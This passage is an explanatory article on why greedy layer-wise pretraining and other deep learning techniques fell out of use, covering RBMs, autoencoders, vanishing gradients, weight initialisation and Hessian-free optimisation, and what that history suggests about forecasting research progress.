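# Abandoned deep learning techniques and what they reveal about forecasting research progress

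## What does it mean for a deep learning technique to be abandoned?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, and its working methods change quickly. An abandoned technique is one that practitioners once treated as standard or widely recommended but no longer use by default, whether or not anyone showed it to fail.

The best-known example is greedy layer-wise pretraining, the method that revived the field. Before 2006, researchers believed that deep networks were too difficult to train on labelled examples, according to Yoshua Bengio's survey *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013). Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto then succeeded by first training the layers one at a time on unlabelled data, then training the whole network on the task of interest. Each layer was trained as a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a small network with a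 single layer of hidden units. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) dates the expression "deep learning" to about the same time.

In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines* (2024), Hinton said that stacks of RBMs "helped unleash the deep learning revolution" between 2006 and 2011, and that by 2012 Google had speech recognition systems built on them in production. In 2016, Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and Aaron Courville wrote in *Representation Learning*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, that researchers had "largely abandoned" unsupervised pretraining, the family of methods that includes stacked RBMs, except in language processing. No decisive experiment had gone against it. Hinton compared stacked RBMs to an enzyme because they helped researchers make the transition to deep learning and weren't needed afterward.

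So a technique can be very important, work as claimed, and still fall out of use within ten years. Knowing what such techniques are for helps explain how this happens.

### How a network learns

A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) writes this as σ(w·x + b), where x is the inputs, w the weights, b the bias and σ the activation function. Units side by side form a layer, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. The activation function has to be nonlinear because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer could.

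Training means finding good weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and the gradient of the loss shows how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Backpropagation computes all of those slopes efficiently. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers with the chain rule. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data at each step. This speeds up training, and the noise it introduces helps performance on new data, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

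A labelled example is an input paired with its correct answer, such as a photograph with the word "motorcycle". Unlabelled data are the inputs alone. Labelling usually takes human effort and unlabelled data are plentiful, so methods that learn from unlabelled data are appealing.

Training can fail at optimisation, where the network doesn't fit even the examples it trains on, or at generalisation, where it fits them well but does badly on new ones. Regularisation is anything that improves performance on new data by restricting how the network can fit its training data. People who use a technique can be mistaken about which problem it addresses. Researchers introduced layer-wise pretraining to get deep networks to train at all, but *Representation Learning* points out that in some experiments it lowered the error on new data without changing the error on the training data.

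### The vanishing gradient

Much of the difficulty before 2006 came from the activation function. The earliest artificial units used a step function, which outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that gradient descent cannot work with a step function because the slope is zero wherever it is defined. Researchers in the 1980s therefore moved to smooth curves, chiefly the sigmoid and the related hyperbolic tangent (tanh). The rectified linear unit (ReLU) later largely replaced both in deep networks.

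| Function | Formula | Output range | Slope | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) | 0 to 1 | σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) | 0.25, at x = 0 |
| Tanh | tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)) | −1 to 1 | 1 − tanh²(x) | 1, at x = 0 |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 upwards | 0 for negative x, 1 for positive x | 1 |

Tanh is a stretched and shifted sigmoid: tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. Both curves flatten for large positive or negative inputs. A unit on the flat part is saturated, and almost no gradient passes through it.

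In a chain of layers with one unit each, every layer multiplies the error signal passing back through it by the connection's weight and the slope of the unit's activation function. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so ten layers multiply the signal by at most 0.25^10, about one in a million, before counting the weights. The weights near the input therefore receive almost no information about how to change and stay close to their random starting values.

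Larger weights do not make up for this. Hochreiter explained why in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* (1998), which studied recurrent networks. These networks feed their own outputs back in as inputs, so every time step acts like one more layer. Each factor in the product stays below 1 as long as the weight is below 4, and weights at the start of training normally are. A larger weight also pushes the unit towards saturation. Suppose the incoming activation is 0.5 and there is no bias. A weight of 4 gives a total input of 2, where the sigmoid's slope is about 0.105, so the layer multiplies the signal by 0.42. Doubling the weight to 8 gives an input of 4 and a slope of about 0.018, which lowers the factor to 0.14.

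Real layers have many units, so the error signal is a sum over every path through the network. Adding units raises the expected size of that sum, but terms of opposite sign can cancel, so Hochreiter did not consider width a reliable remedy. The effect also appeared in experiments. In one, a network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence to predict the last. Real-time recurrent learning, a standard training method of the period, succeeded in up to 78% of trials when the gap was four steps and in none when it was ten. Long short-term memory (LSTM), an architecture that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed to carry the error signal back at constant strength, succeeded in every trial with a gap of 100 steps.

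The ReLU is a much simpler way to deal with the slopes. A unit with positive input has a slope of exactly 1, and a unit with negative input passes nothing back. Along any path where all the units have positive input, the product of the slopes is therefore 1 at any depth, which removes the built-in factor of one in a million. The weights still multiply, so badly chosen starting weights can shrink or inflate the signal, and a textbook as recent as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still has a section on the vanishing gradient.

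### Four fates

"Abandoned" covers at least four different things that can happen to a technique.

A technique can be refuted when an experiment or a proof shows that it does not do what people wanted from it. Larger weights and a higher learning rate, as cures for vanishing gradients, are fair examples. A higher learning rate scales up all the updates together and, as Hochreiter noted, does not change the ratio between long-range and short-range signals. Clean refutations of widely used techniques seem to be uncommon, because results depend so much on the task. *Representation Learning* cites a 2015 study by Ma and colleagues of pretraining in models that predict chemical activity. Pretraining was slightly harmful on average but significantly helpful for many of the individual tasks, so it is hard to say what the result refutes.

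Stacked RBMs were mostly abandoned for a different reason. They still work as well as they did in 2006, but they became unnecessary because the problem they solved was solved in other ways. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in the review article *Representation Learning*, reported that layer-wise pretraining brought little or no improvement once a network had a good initialisation, a suitable activation function and a long enough training run. A researcher quoted in *Deep Learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) recalled discovering that RBMs weren't needed because "we could just change the nonlinearity". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) calls the deep networks that Hinton built with RBMs a milestone, and adds that other methods later matched their performance.

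Most people probably think of an abandoned technique as one that was replaced by something better, and the sigmoid fits that description well. ReLU is simpler and easier to train, and has largely replaced it in hidden layers, according to *Multilayer Perceptrons*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. The sigmoid is still used in output units that have to produce a probability and in the gates that control the flow of information in some recurrent networks. Better methods also replaced pretraining in some settings. On medium-sized image collections with roughly 5,000 labelled examples per class, supervised networks with newer forms of regularisation outperformed it. The same technique can therefore meet different fates in different uses.

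Finally, researchers can abandon a technique without testing it fairly. Frank Rosenblatt's neural network of 1957 had adjustable weights only between its middle (hidden) layer and its output layer, and had trouble with problems as simple as "one or the other but not both". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described these limits in a 1969 book. Their criticism of Rosenblatt's network was correct, but they had not tested networks whose hidden layers also learn. A hiatus in funding for all neural network research followed, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams used backpropagation to train networks with a hidden layer on tasks that no network can solve without one.

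The history of pretraining also includes a milder form of abandonment. The most thorough experiments on why it worked, by Erhan and colleagues in 2010, came before ReLU and the newer regularisation methods were in common use. Six years later, when most of the field had moved on, *Representation Learning* acknowledged that less was known about what pretraining would add to a modern network.

Neural networks came back after 1969, and a technique can return after any of the four fates. Returning should be easiest after desertion, because there is no negative result to overturn, and hardest after a real refutation. A technique that became unnecessary can return if the problem it solved comes back, for instance when labels are scarce again.

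### What can survive

When an abandoned technique returns, it is rarely the same as before. A technique combines an aim, a principle, an implementation and an explanation of why it works, and researchers can abandon or revive one of these without the others.

The aim of the 2006 method was to train deep networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. That aim has survived and is now taken for granted. The principle, learning from unlabelled data first, was older than the method. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* describes a conceptually similar unsupervised stack from 1991. The principle also remained in use in language processing after the method was abandoned. By 2016 it was common there to pretrain once on billions of words and reuse the result for tasks with few labels. Only the implementation, a stack of RBMs, has disappeared.

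The explanation for why pretraining worked fared worst of all. When pretraining became popular, researchers thought it placed the network near a good local minimum, a point from which every small step increases the loss, and away from poor ones. By the time *Representation Learning* was published, researchers no longer considered local minima a serious problem. *Representation Learning* says that ordinary training usually does not reach such a point. It still says that the starting weights could strongly affect the result, but calls this the least understood part of the subject. Pretraining had helped on many tasks even though the accepted explanation for its success was probably wrong. This is a reason for caution when predicting a technique's future from the theory behind it.

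These distinctions determine what a forecast is about. Suppose someone had asked in 2010 whether "pretraining" would be standard practice in 2016. Even a forecaster with perfect foresight could not have answered the question as worded, because the answer depended on which kind of pretraining was meant. It turned out to be no for stacks of RBMs, yes for learning from unlabelled text before a task with few labels, and no for images, although the answer for images changed again later.

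Predicting each fate also requires different evidence. Careful experiments on a technique can help to settle in advance whether it will be refuted, but whether it will become unnecessary depends on what other people invent. Even if every result reported for RBM pretraining in 2007 had been correct and replicated, researchers could not have predicted from those results that a change of activation function would remove much of the reason to use it. Desertion also depends on money and attention, which accuracy measurements don't capture.

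A forecast that a technique will still be "in use" needs to specify the kind of use. The sigmoid will very likely still be used in gates and output units in 2030, so a forecaster could easily be right by predicting that it will be in use. But researchers in 1990 would have been wrong about whether it would remain the default in the hidden layers of new networks.

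## How did greedy layer-wise pretraining work, and why was it thought necessary?

In the early 2000s, researchers had good theoretical reasons to want deep networks, but their attempts to train them had mostly gone badly. In theory, deep networks can compute some functions with far fewer parameters than shallow ones. One example is the parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its d inputs are 1. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues noted in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2007) that a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of d² parameters to compute parity, while a network with about log₂ d layers needs only on the order of d. For some other functions, the saving is exponential.

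Networks with many layers generally did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often did worse. Bengio and colleagues cited a 1992 paper for this and added that few people had reported such results, because they were negative. So the belief that deep networks didn't train well rested on few published results and a lot of unpublished experience. The usual explanation was that gradient descent from random weights gets stuck in poor solutions.

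The clearest demonstration used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, trained one on synthetic images of curves. Its layers shrank from 784 units to 6 in six steps and then widened again. With pretraining, the reconstruction error fell quickly. When training started from random weights, the error did not fall, even after hundreds of passes through the data. A shallow autoencoder, with one layer of 532 units between the image and the six-unit code, did learn from random weights, though much more slowly than with pretraining. The deep network therefore failed because of its depth rather than the task.

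Pretraining was a way to find better starting weights. It needed a method for training a single layer without labels, and the first one was the restricted Boltzmann machine.

### The restricted Boltzmann machine

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, such as the pixels of an image, and a layer of hidden units, which come to represent features of the data. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and each connection has a single weight that applies in both directions. Units in the same layer are not connected. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0).

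Every combination of on and off states has an energy:

E(v, h) = − Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ cⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

Here vᵢ is the state of visible unit i, hⱼ the state of hidden unit j, bᵢ and cⱼ their biases, and wᵢⱼ the weight between them. In his Nobel lecture Hinton glossed energy as "badness". Leaving biases aside, the goodness of a combination is the sum of the weights between pairs of active units, and the energy is minus the goodness. The RBM gives low-energy combinations a high probability:

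P(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h)) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible combinations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 2 to pixel A and −1 to pixel B, and there are no biases. If A and the hidden unit are on and B is off, the energy is −2, so this combination is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as all three being off. Turning B on raises the energy to −1 and lowers that ratio to about 2.7. The hidden unit therefore detects images in which A is bright and B is dark.

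The missing connections within each layer make an RBM practical. Once the pixels are fixed, the hidden units are independent of one another, and each is on with probability

P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(cⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼ)

where σ is the sigmoid. In the example that gives 0.88 when only A is on and 0.73 when both pixels are on. The same formula with the roles reversed gives the pixels from the hidden units. A computer can therefore update a whole layer in one step. The formula is also exactly what a layer of sigmoid units computes, so the weights of a trained RBM can go straight into an ordinary neural network.

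### One step of contrastive divergence

Training an RBM means raising the probability it assigns to the training data. The slope for each weight has a simple form:

slope of log P(v) with respect to wᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩model

The first term is how often pixel i and hidden unit j are on together when the pixels hold real training images. The second is how often they are on together when the RBM runs freely, with each layer updating the other until the statistics settle. The second term is slow to compute because settling can take a very long time and has to be repeated for every weight update.

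Contrastive divergence, which Hinton had introduced in 2002, stops the free run almost as soon as it starts. In its most common form, one update goes as follows:

1. Set the visible units to a training image, and switch each hidden unit on with the probability given above.
2. Record which pairs of visible and hidden units are on together.
3. Rebuild the image from the hidden units.
4. Compute the hidden units again from the rebuilt image, and record the pairs a second time.
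5. Change each weight by ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩rebuilt), where ε is the learning rate.

If a pixel and a hidden unit are on together for 60% of the real images and 45% of the rebuilt ones, an update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight between them by 0.015. When the two percentages match, the weight stops changing.

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) explained in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* that this differs from the true gradient because it ignores how changing the weights also changes the rebuilt images. They used it anyway because it worked well and was much faster. According to Hinton and Salakhutdinov, the exact procedure also has far more sampling noise.

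### Stacking and fine-tuning

A single layer of features models most images poorly, so the researcher adds more layers. After training the first RBM, the researcher freezes its weights, passes every training image through it and trains a second RBM on the resulting hidden activities. A third RBM learns from the hidden activities of the second, and so on. The procedure is greedy because it trains each layer to model its own input as well as possible, without considering how that affects the layers above. Hinton and colleagues called the finished stack a deep belief net.

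They also proved that adding a layer never reduces a lower bound on the log probability that the model assigns to the data. But the proof assumes that each layer is trained exactly, and they acknowledged that contrastive divergence "voids the guarantee". The simplest version of the proof also assumes layers of equal size, while theirs had 500, 500 and 2,000 units. And the proof is about how well the network models images, not how well it classifies them. It was a good reason to try the method, but only experiments could justify using it.

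Their main experiment used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28. The network had about 1.7 million weights. Ten label units fed into the top RBM along with the second hidden layer, so the network learned to model images and labels together. Greedy training took a few hours per layer and gave a test error of 2.49%. Hinton and colleagues then fine-tuned all the layers together with a slower algorithm, which let the upper layers influence the lower ones. After about a week of training in total, the error was 1.25%.

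Fine-tuning therefore halved the error, and greedy training alone would not have beaten a good conventional network. A recent result suggests that this disadvantage of greedy training depends on network size. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) reports that in *self-supervised* networks, whose training targets come from the data itself, layer-by-layer training catches up with joint training as the layers get wider. Layer-by-layer training overtook joint training in the widest of the smaller networks, but not in the deeper ones, which the experimenters could not make wide enough.

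Hinton and colleagues' network had an error rate of 1.25%, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine, the strongest rival among standard methods, and 1.51% for the best conventional network with two hidden layers. The gap between the two neural networks amounts to 26 of the 10,000 test images. When Hinton and colleagues trained their network for another six weeks to see whether it would improve, its error fluctuated between 1.12% and 1.31%.

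The comparison also used a version of the task in which the pixels could be in any fixed, scrambled order, so no method could exploit the fact that some pixels are neighbours. Convolutional networks do exploit it, by applying the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Hinton and colleagues' list of results for comparison included a convolutional network trained with ordinary backpropagation, which had an error rate of 0.95%, and another that reached 0.4% using artificially distorted training images. Their claim that pretraining was needed applied to densely connected networks like their own, not to convolutional ones.

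Hinton and Salakhutdinov simplified the method into the form that most later work used. They left the labels out of pretraining. After training a stack with the same layer sizes, they attached ten output units and fine-tuned the whole network with backpropagation, using a low learning rate to avoid disturbing the pretrained weights too much. This gave an error of 1.2%. In their autoencoder experiments, changing the details of pretraining, including its length and learning rate, made no significant difference after fine-tuning. They concluded that the exact weights didn't matter as long as pretraining found a good region to start from.

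### Autoencoders in place of RBMs

If the exact weights don't matter, the RBM may not matter either. Bengio and colleagues tested this by keeping the layer-by-layer procedure and replacing the RBM with a small autoencoder with one hidden layer. They released a first version as a technical report on 21 August 2006, less than four weeks after Hinton and Salakhutdinov's paper appeared.

For an input x with values between 0 and 1, the hidden layer computes a code and then tries to rebuild the input from it:

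code = σ(b + W′x)

rebuilt input p = σ(c + W · code)

W is the weight matrix, W′ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, and b and c are biases. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the input and its reconstruction:

R = − Σ [xᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Ordinary gradient descent can do this without random sampling or approximating the gradient. The code then becomes the input to the next autoencoder, and fine-tuning proceeds as before.

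An autoencoder is trained to rebuild each image accurately, while an RBM is trained only to make the rebuilt images, as a group, resemble the training images. The RBM can therefore turn one image into another without penalty, as long as the overall frequencies are right.

An autoencoder whose hidden layer is as large as its input could in principle just copy the input and learn nothing useful. In practice, Bengio and colleagues found that networks whose layers did not shrink still performed well on new data. They suspected that a penalty on large weights, combined with stochastic gradient descent, kept the network from simply copying. In 2008 Pascal Vincent and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly by introducing the denoising autoencoder. It can't succeed by copying, because it has to rebuild the original input from a version in which a random subset of the values has been set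 to zero.

### The result that didn't fit

Bengio and colleagues compared five ways of training a digit classifier on MNIST. Four used networks with three hidden layers, typically with 500 to 1,000 units per layer, and the fifth used a network with a single hidden layer. They chose the layer sizes using a separate validation set. They then repeated the comparison with only 20 units in the top hidden layer.

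| Network | Test error | Training error, 20-unit top layer | Test error, 20-unit top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, pretrained with RBMs (deep belief net) | 1.2% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Deep, pretrained with autoencoders | 1.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Deep, pretrained layer by layer with labels | 2.0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Deep, no pretraining | 2.4% | 0.59% | 2.2% |
| Shallow, no pretraining | 1.9% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

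In the first column, the deep network without pretraining had a higher test error than the shallow one, which is consistent with the old belief about depth. Autoencoders did nearly as well as RBMs, so the general idea did not depend on a particular building block. Training each layer with labels, as the hidden layer of a small temporary classifier, was considerably less effective than training it without them. Bengio and colleagues suggested that this procedure was too greedy, because a layer that learns only to predict the label may throw away information that it can't use by itself but that later layers could have used.

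Bengio and colleagues believed that pretraining worked by helping optimisation. If so, the networks without pretraining should have had trouble fitting the training images, but even the worst of them misclassified only 0.004% of the training set. They called this "troubling" and suggested an explanation. The top two layers of a deep network amount to a wide shallow network, which could fit the training set from almost any input, including the output of badly trained lower layers. The low training error would then hide how badly the lower layers were trained.

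Bengio and colleagues tested this idea by using a top layer of only 20 units, which can't fit the training set unless the layers below do something useful. Without pretraining, the deep network's training error rose to 0.59%, while the pretrained networks stayed at zero. They took this as clear confirmation.

This was reasonable evidence, but one result in the table doesn't fit it well. With the small top layer, the deep network without pretraining fitted the training data worse than with the larger one, but its error on new images was slightly lower, at 2.2% instead of 2.4%. That suggests the network with the larger layer had been overfitting. The difference may also be noise, because Bengio and colleagues found that results without pretraining varied enormously with the starting weights.

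Pretraining helped on some of their other data sets but not all. On the task of predicting the next month's return on cotton futures, pretraining with RBMs adapted to continuous inputs cut the *training* error from 45.2% to 35.7%, which does look like an optimisation benefit. Test error fell from 43.0% to 35.8%. On a standard regression task about abalone, a shellfish, pretraining made practically no difference. Bengio and colleagues expected this kind of variation because pretraining learns the structure of the inputs, which can't help much when that structure has little to do with the answer. For such cases they proposed letting the labels influence the first layer as well, which cut the test error on cotton further, to 31.4%.

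### From optimisation to regularisation

Three years later, the same Montreal laboratory reached a different conclusion. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) trained networks from many more random starting points than earlier studies, which had used one or a handful. For MNIST, they first searched for good settings, trying each from 10 starting points, then trained networks from up to 400 more. They compared networks pretrained with RBMs or denoising autoencoders to networks without pretraining, all with one to five hidden layers of sigmoid units.

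With pretraining, test error fell steadily as the network grew from one hidden layer to four, but performance got worse at five. Without pretraining, the error rose after two layers, the results became much more variable, and networks with five layers could not be trained.

If pretraining helps optimisation, it should lower the training error, whereas if it acts as a regulariser, it should lower the test error while leaving the training error the same or higher. Among networks with two or three hidden layers, the pretrained ones did not generally fit the training data better, but they did better on new images than networks without pretraining that had the same training error. Pretraining more of the layers raised the final training error.

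The effect of layer size also suggested that pretraining acted as a regulariser. Regularisation should help large networks, which can overfit, and hurt small ones, which have no capacity to spare. Erhan and colleagues tried layers of 25 to 800 units and found that pretraining did hurt the small networks and help the large ones. It is hard to see why an aid to optimisation would do that.

Erhan and colleagues then repeated the 20-unit experiment without early stopping, which Bengio and colleagues had used to end training when the error on validation images stopped improving. Early stopping is a form of regularisation, and it may have halted the networks without pretraining before they had finished fitting the data. When training ran longer, the pretrained networks ended with a higher training error and a lower test error than the networks without pretraining, so the main evidence for the optimisation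 account had depended on early stopping.

In Erhan and colleagues' account, the starting point restricts where training ends up. All possible settings of the weights can be divided into basins, such that gradient descent started anywhere in a basin ends at the same low point. Random weights land in basin k with some probability rₖ, and pretrained weights land there with a different probability πₖ. If training never leaves the basin it starts in, a very small πₖ works like a heavy penalty on every solution in basin k. Pretraining favours basins whose weights capture the structure of the images. Erhan and colleagues offered this only as an illustration, because nobody can calculate these probabilities for a real network. It did match their plot of the functions computed by 50 networks of each type, in which the pretrained networks occupied a small region that the others never entered.

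Standard regularisers could not reproduce the benefit. Penalties on large weights helped a little on MNIST but nowhere near as much as pretraining.

Erhan and colleagues also tested whether pretraining helps only by giving the weights a better size. They built a histogram of each layer's pretrained weights and drew new random weights from it. If size were all that mattered, these networks should have matched the pretrained ones. With two hidden layers, the test errors were 1.77% for the usual random weights, 1.69% for weights drawn from the histogram and 1.37% for pretraining. With one hidden layer, the histogram weights did slightly worse than the usual random ones.

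This rules out weight size as the explanation in shallow networks. But networks with one or two hidden layers trained acceptably without pretraining. The reported test didn't cover four or five layers, where random initialization failed, so it left open whether better-scaled random weights could make a deep network trainable.

The regularisation account applied to classifiers, but it did not cover the deep autoencoder of 2006, which could not fit even its training data without pretraining. Erhan and colleagues accepted this as a strong sign of an optimisation effect and guessed that the autoencoder's narrow middle layer was the reason.

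### Would more labelled data make pretraining redundant?

A regulariser normally matters less as the amount of data grows, because a network with enough examples is unlikely to overfit. If pretraining were a normal regulariser, its benefit should shrink with more labelled data. Erhan and colleagues tested this with InfiniteMNIST, which randomly stretches and bends the MNIST images to produce a practically endless supply of digits.

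The networks without pretraining received 10 million updates on labelled examples. The pretrained networks received the same number of updates, but the first 2.5 million used no labels. Erhan and colleagues measured the error on each new block of examples as it arrived. The advantage of pretraining lasted throughout training, for networks with one hidden layer and for those with three. Penalties on large weights behaved like normal regularisers and did not help here, and their best setting was zero.

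Erhan and colleagues called this perhaps their most surprising finding. They attributed it to the lasting influence of early examples. Weights grow during training, which makes the network more nonlinear and gradient descent less able to move to a different basin. To check this explanation, they replaced one million of the 10 million examples at a time and measured how much the final network changed. Replacing early examples generally changed it more than replacing later ones, except for the very last, and pretrained networks were less sensitive overall.

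The experiment also revived optimisation as a possible explanation. On this stream of data, a pretrained network with one hidden layer had a lower error than one without pretraining, even on the examples it had trained on. When new examples never run out, training error and test error converge, so comparing them no longer distinguishes the two explanations as it had on MNIST. Erhan and colleagues conceded that the contradiction between the two effects appeared unresolved "on the surface", but argued that their account of basins and early examples was consistent with both.

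The finding seemed to imply that pretraining would stay useful however many labels people collected, but it came from a narrow set of conditions. The 10 million images were all digits, made by varying the same MNIST originals, so they offered much less variety than 10 million independent photographs would. Each configuration ran from a single random starting point, whereas the MNIST results came from hundreds. The networks had sigmoid units, at most three hidden layers and a constant learning rate. Erhan and colleagues acknowledged that other data might well lead to different conclusions. They had varied the amount of data but kept the rest of the training method fixed, and researchers soon changed that method.

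## What made layer-wise pretraining unnecessary?

Between 2010 and 2013, several groups trained deep networks from random starting weights and matched or beat the results of pretrained networks. One group used faster hardware, and others changed the optimiser, the activation function or how they set the starting weights.

### The old method on faster hardware

In March 2010, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues asked in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* whether backpropagation really failed in deep networks or just needed more time. Few people had checked, because large networks took weeks or months to train on an ordinary processor. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, ran backpropagation about 40 times faster.

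"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) describes five densely connected networks trained on MNIST without pretraining. They had two to nine hidden layers, up to 12.11 million weights, tanh units, and random starting weights between −0.05 and 0.05. Every training image was rotated, stretched and warped before each pass through the data, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice. The best network had five hidden layers and misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test images (0.35%) after 114.5 hours of training. At a fortieth of the speed, that run would have taken about six months.

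A pretrained convolutional network held the previous record, an error rate of 0.39%. A lecture slide titled *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data* gives 0.49% for backpropagation alone in the same study, so pretraining had reduced the errors by ten test images. Cireşan and colleagues never pretrained their own networks, so their result can't show whether pretraining would have helped them. Their 0.35% also isn't comparable with the 1.25% that Hinton and colleagues reported in 2006, because warping the images uses knowledge of handwriting that the 2006 comparison excluded. But their result did refute the belief that deep, densely connected networks could not learn from random weights.

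### Starting weights of the right size

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) investigated what went wrong in ordinary training, concentrating on how the size of a signal changes as it passes through the layers. They worked in the Montreal laboratory that had produced much of the evidence for pretraining.

Take a unit with n_in inputs zᵢ, weights wᵢ and total input s = Σ wᵢzᵢ. If the weights and inputs are independent and average zero, then

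Var(s) = n_in · Var(w) · Var(z)

Close to zero, tanh is almost a straight line with slope 1, so the unit's output has about the same variance as s. Activations therefore keep their size from layer to layer if n_in · Var(w) = 1. The error signal travels the other way and sums over the n_out units in the layer above, so it keeps its size if n_out · Var(w) = 1. Both conditions can't hold when the two layers differ in width. Adding them together gives Glorot and Bengio's compromise:

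Var(w) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

Glorot and Bengio drew each weight uniformly between −√(6/(n_in + n_out)) and +√(6/(n_in + n_out)). This gives the weights a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out), since numbers drawn uniformly between −a and a have variance a²/3.

Researchers at the time usually drew weights uniformly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n). This makes n · Var(w) equal to 1/3, so each layer cuts the variance of the error signal to a third. Five layers cut it to 1/243, which makes a typical error signal about 16 times smaller.

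Glorot and Bengio tested the new initial weights in networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units. On a task with computer-drawn shapes and nine possible answers, the test error of tanh networks fell from 27.15% to 15.60%. The error fell less on real images, from 1.76% to 1.64% on MNIST and from 55.9% to 52.92% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Sigmoid networks with the usual initial weights had an error of 82.61% on the shapes task, where guessing would give about 89%. Their top hidden layer saturated near zero early in training, and with five hidden layers it never recovered. Sigmoid networks pretrained with RBMs did not saturate in this way.

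The new starting weights removed "a good part" of the gap between ordinary and pretrained networks, in Glorot and Bengio's words, but not all of it. The pair also found that in a tanh network with the usual starting weights, the weight gradients were roughly equal in every layer before training, which complicates the vanishing-gradient explanation. The gradient for a weight is the activation below it multiplied by the error signal above it. Activations shrink on the way up and error signals shrink on the way down, so their product stays about the same. The gradients became unequal across layers only once training had begun.

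The formula helps explain why Cireşan and colleagues had so little trouble. Their starting weights had a variance of about 0.00083, so n · Var(w) was 0.83 in a layer of 1,000 units. Their version of tanh had a slope of 1.14 at zero, which raises the factor per layer to about 1.09. Whether by design or by luck, signals stayed almost the same size from layer to layer when their nine-layer network began training.

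### A stronger optimiser

The best evidence that pretraining helped optimisation was still the 2006 deep autoencoder, which had failed to fit even its training data when trained from random weights. Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, trained it from random weights and got a much lower error than pretraining had.

Martens blamed curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose the loss is shaped like a long, narrow valley, with a slope of 1 and a curvature of 100 across it, and a slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.0001 along it. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves 0.01 across the valley but only 0.0001 along it. A much larger learning rate would make it bounce from wall to wall. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, so it moves 0.01 across the valley and 100 along it. Gradient descent can make so little progress in such a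 valley that it seems to have reached a local minimum.

Newton's method needs the Hessian, a table of the curvature for every pair of weights. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation never builds the table. It needs only the product of the Hessian H and a direction d, which it can get from two gradients:

Hd ≈ [gradient at (θ + εd) − gradient at θ] / ε

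Here θ stands for all the weights and ε is a small number. A standard procedure called conjugate gradient then uses a series of these products to find a good step. (Martens's final version computed the products in a more stable way and replaced the Hessian with a close relative.) Each step takes a lot of computation, but Martens rarely needed more than 200 of them, compared with tens of thousands for stochastic gradient descent.

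He used the same networks and data as Hinton and Salakhutdinov and ran their method longer than they had. The errors below are average squared reconstruction errors.

| Method | Curves, training | Curves, test | Digits, training | Digits, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then ordinary fine-tuning | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2.31 | 2.72 |
| Hessian-free from random weights | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.64 | 2.78 |
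| Hessian-free from pretrained weights | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.63 | 2.46 |

With the stronger optimiser, pretraining still made training faster but made almost no difference to the final training error. On digits, it also lowered the test error, even with a penalty on large weights. With that penalty, the test error was 2.55 starting from random weights and 2.28 starting from pretrained ones. These results separate the two explanations that Erhan and colleagues had struggled to tell apart. The stronger optimiser made pretraining mostly unnecessary for fitting the data, but pretraining was still useful as a regulariser.

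### Rectifiers and labelled data

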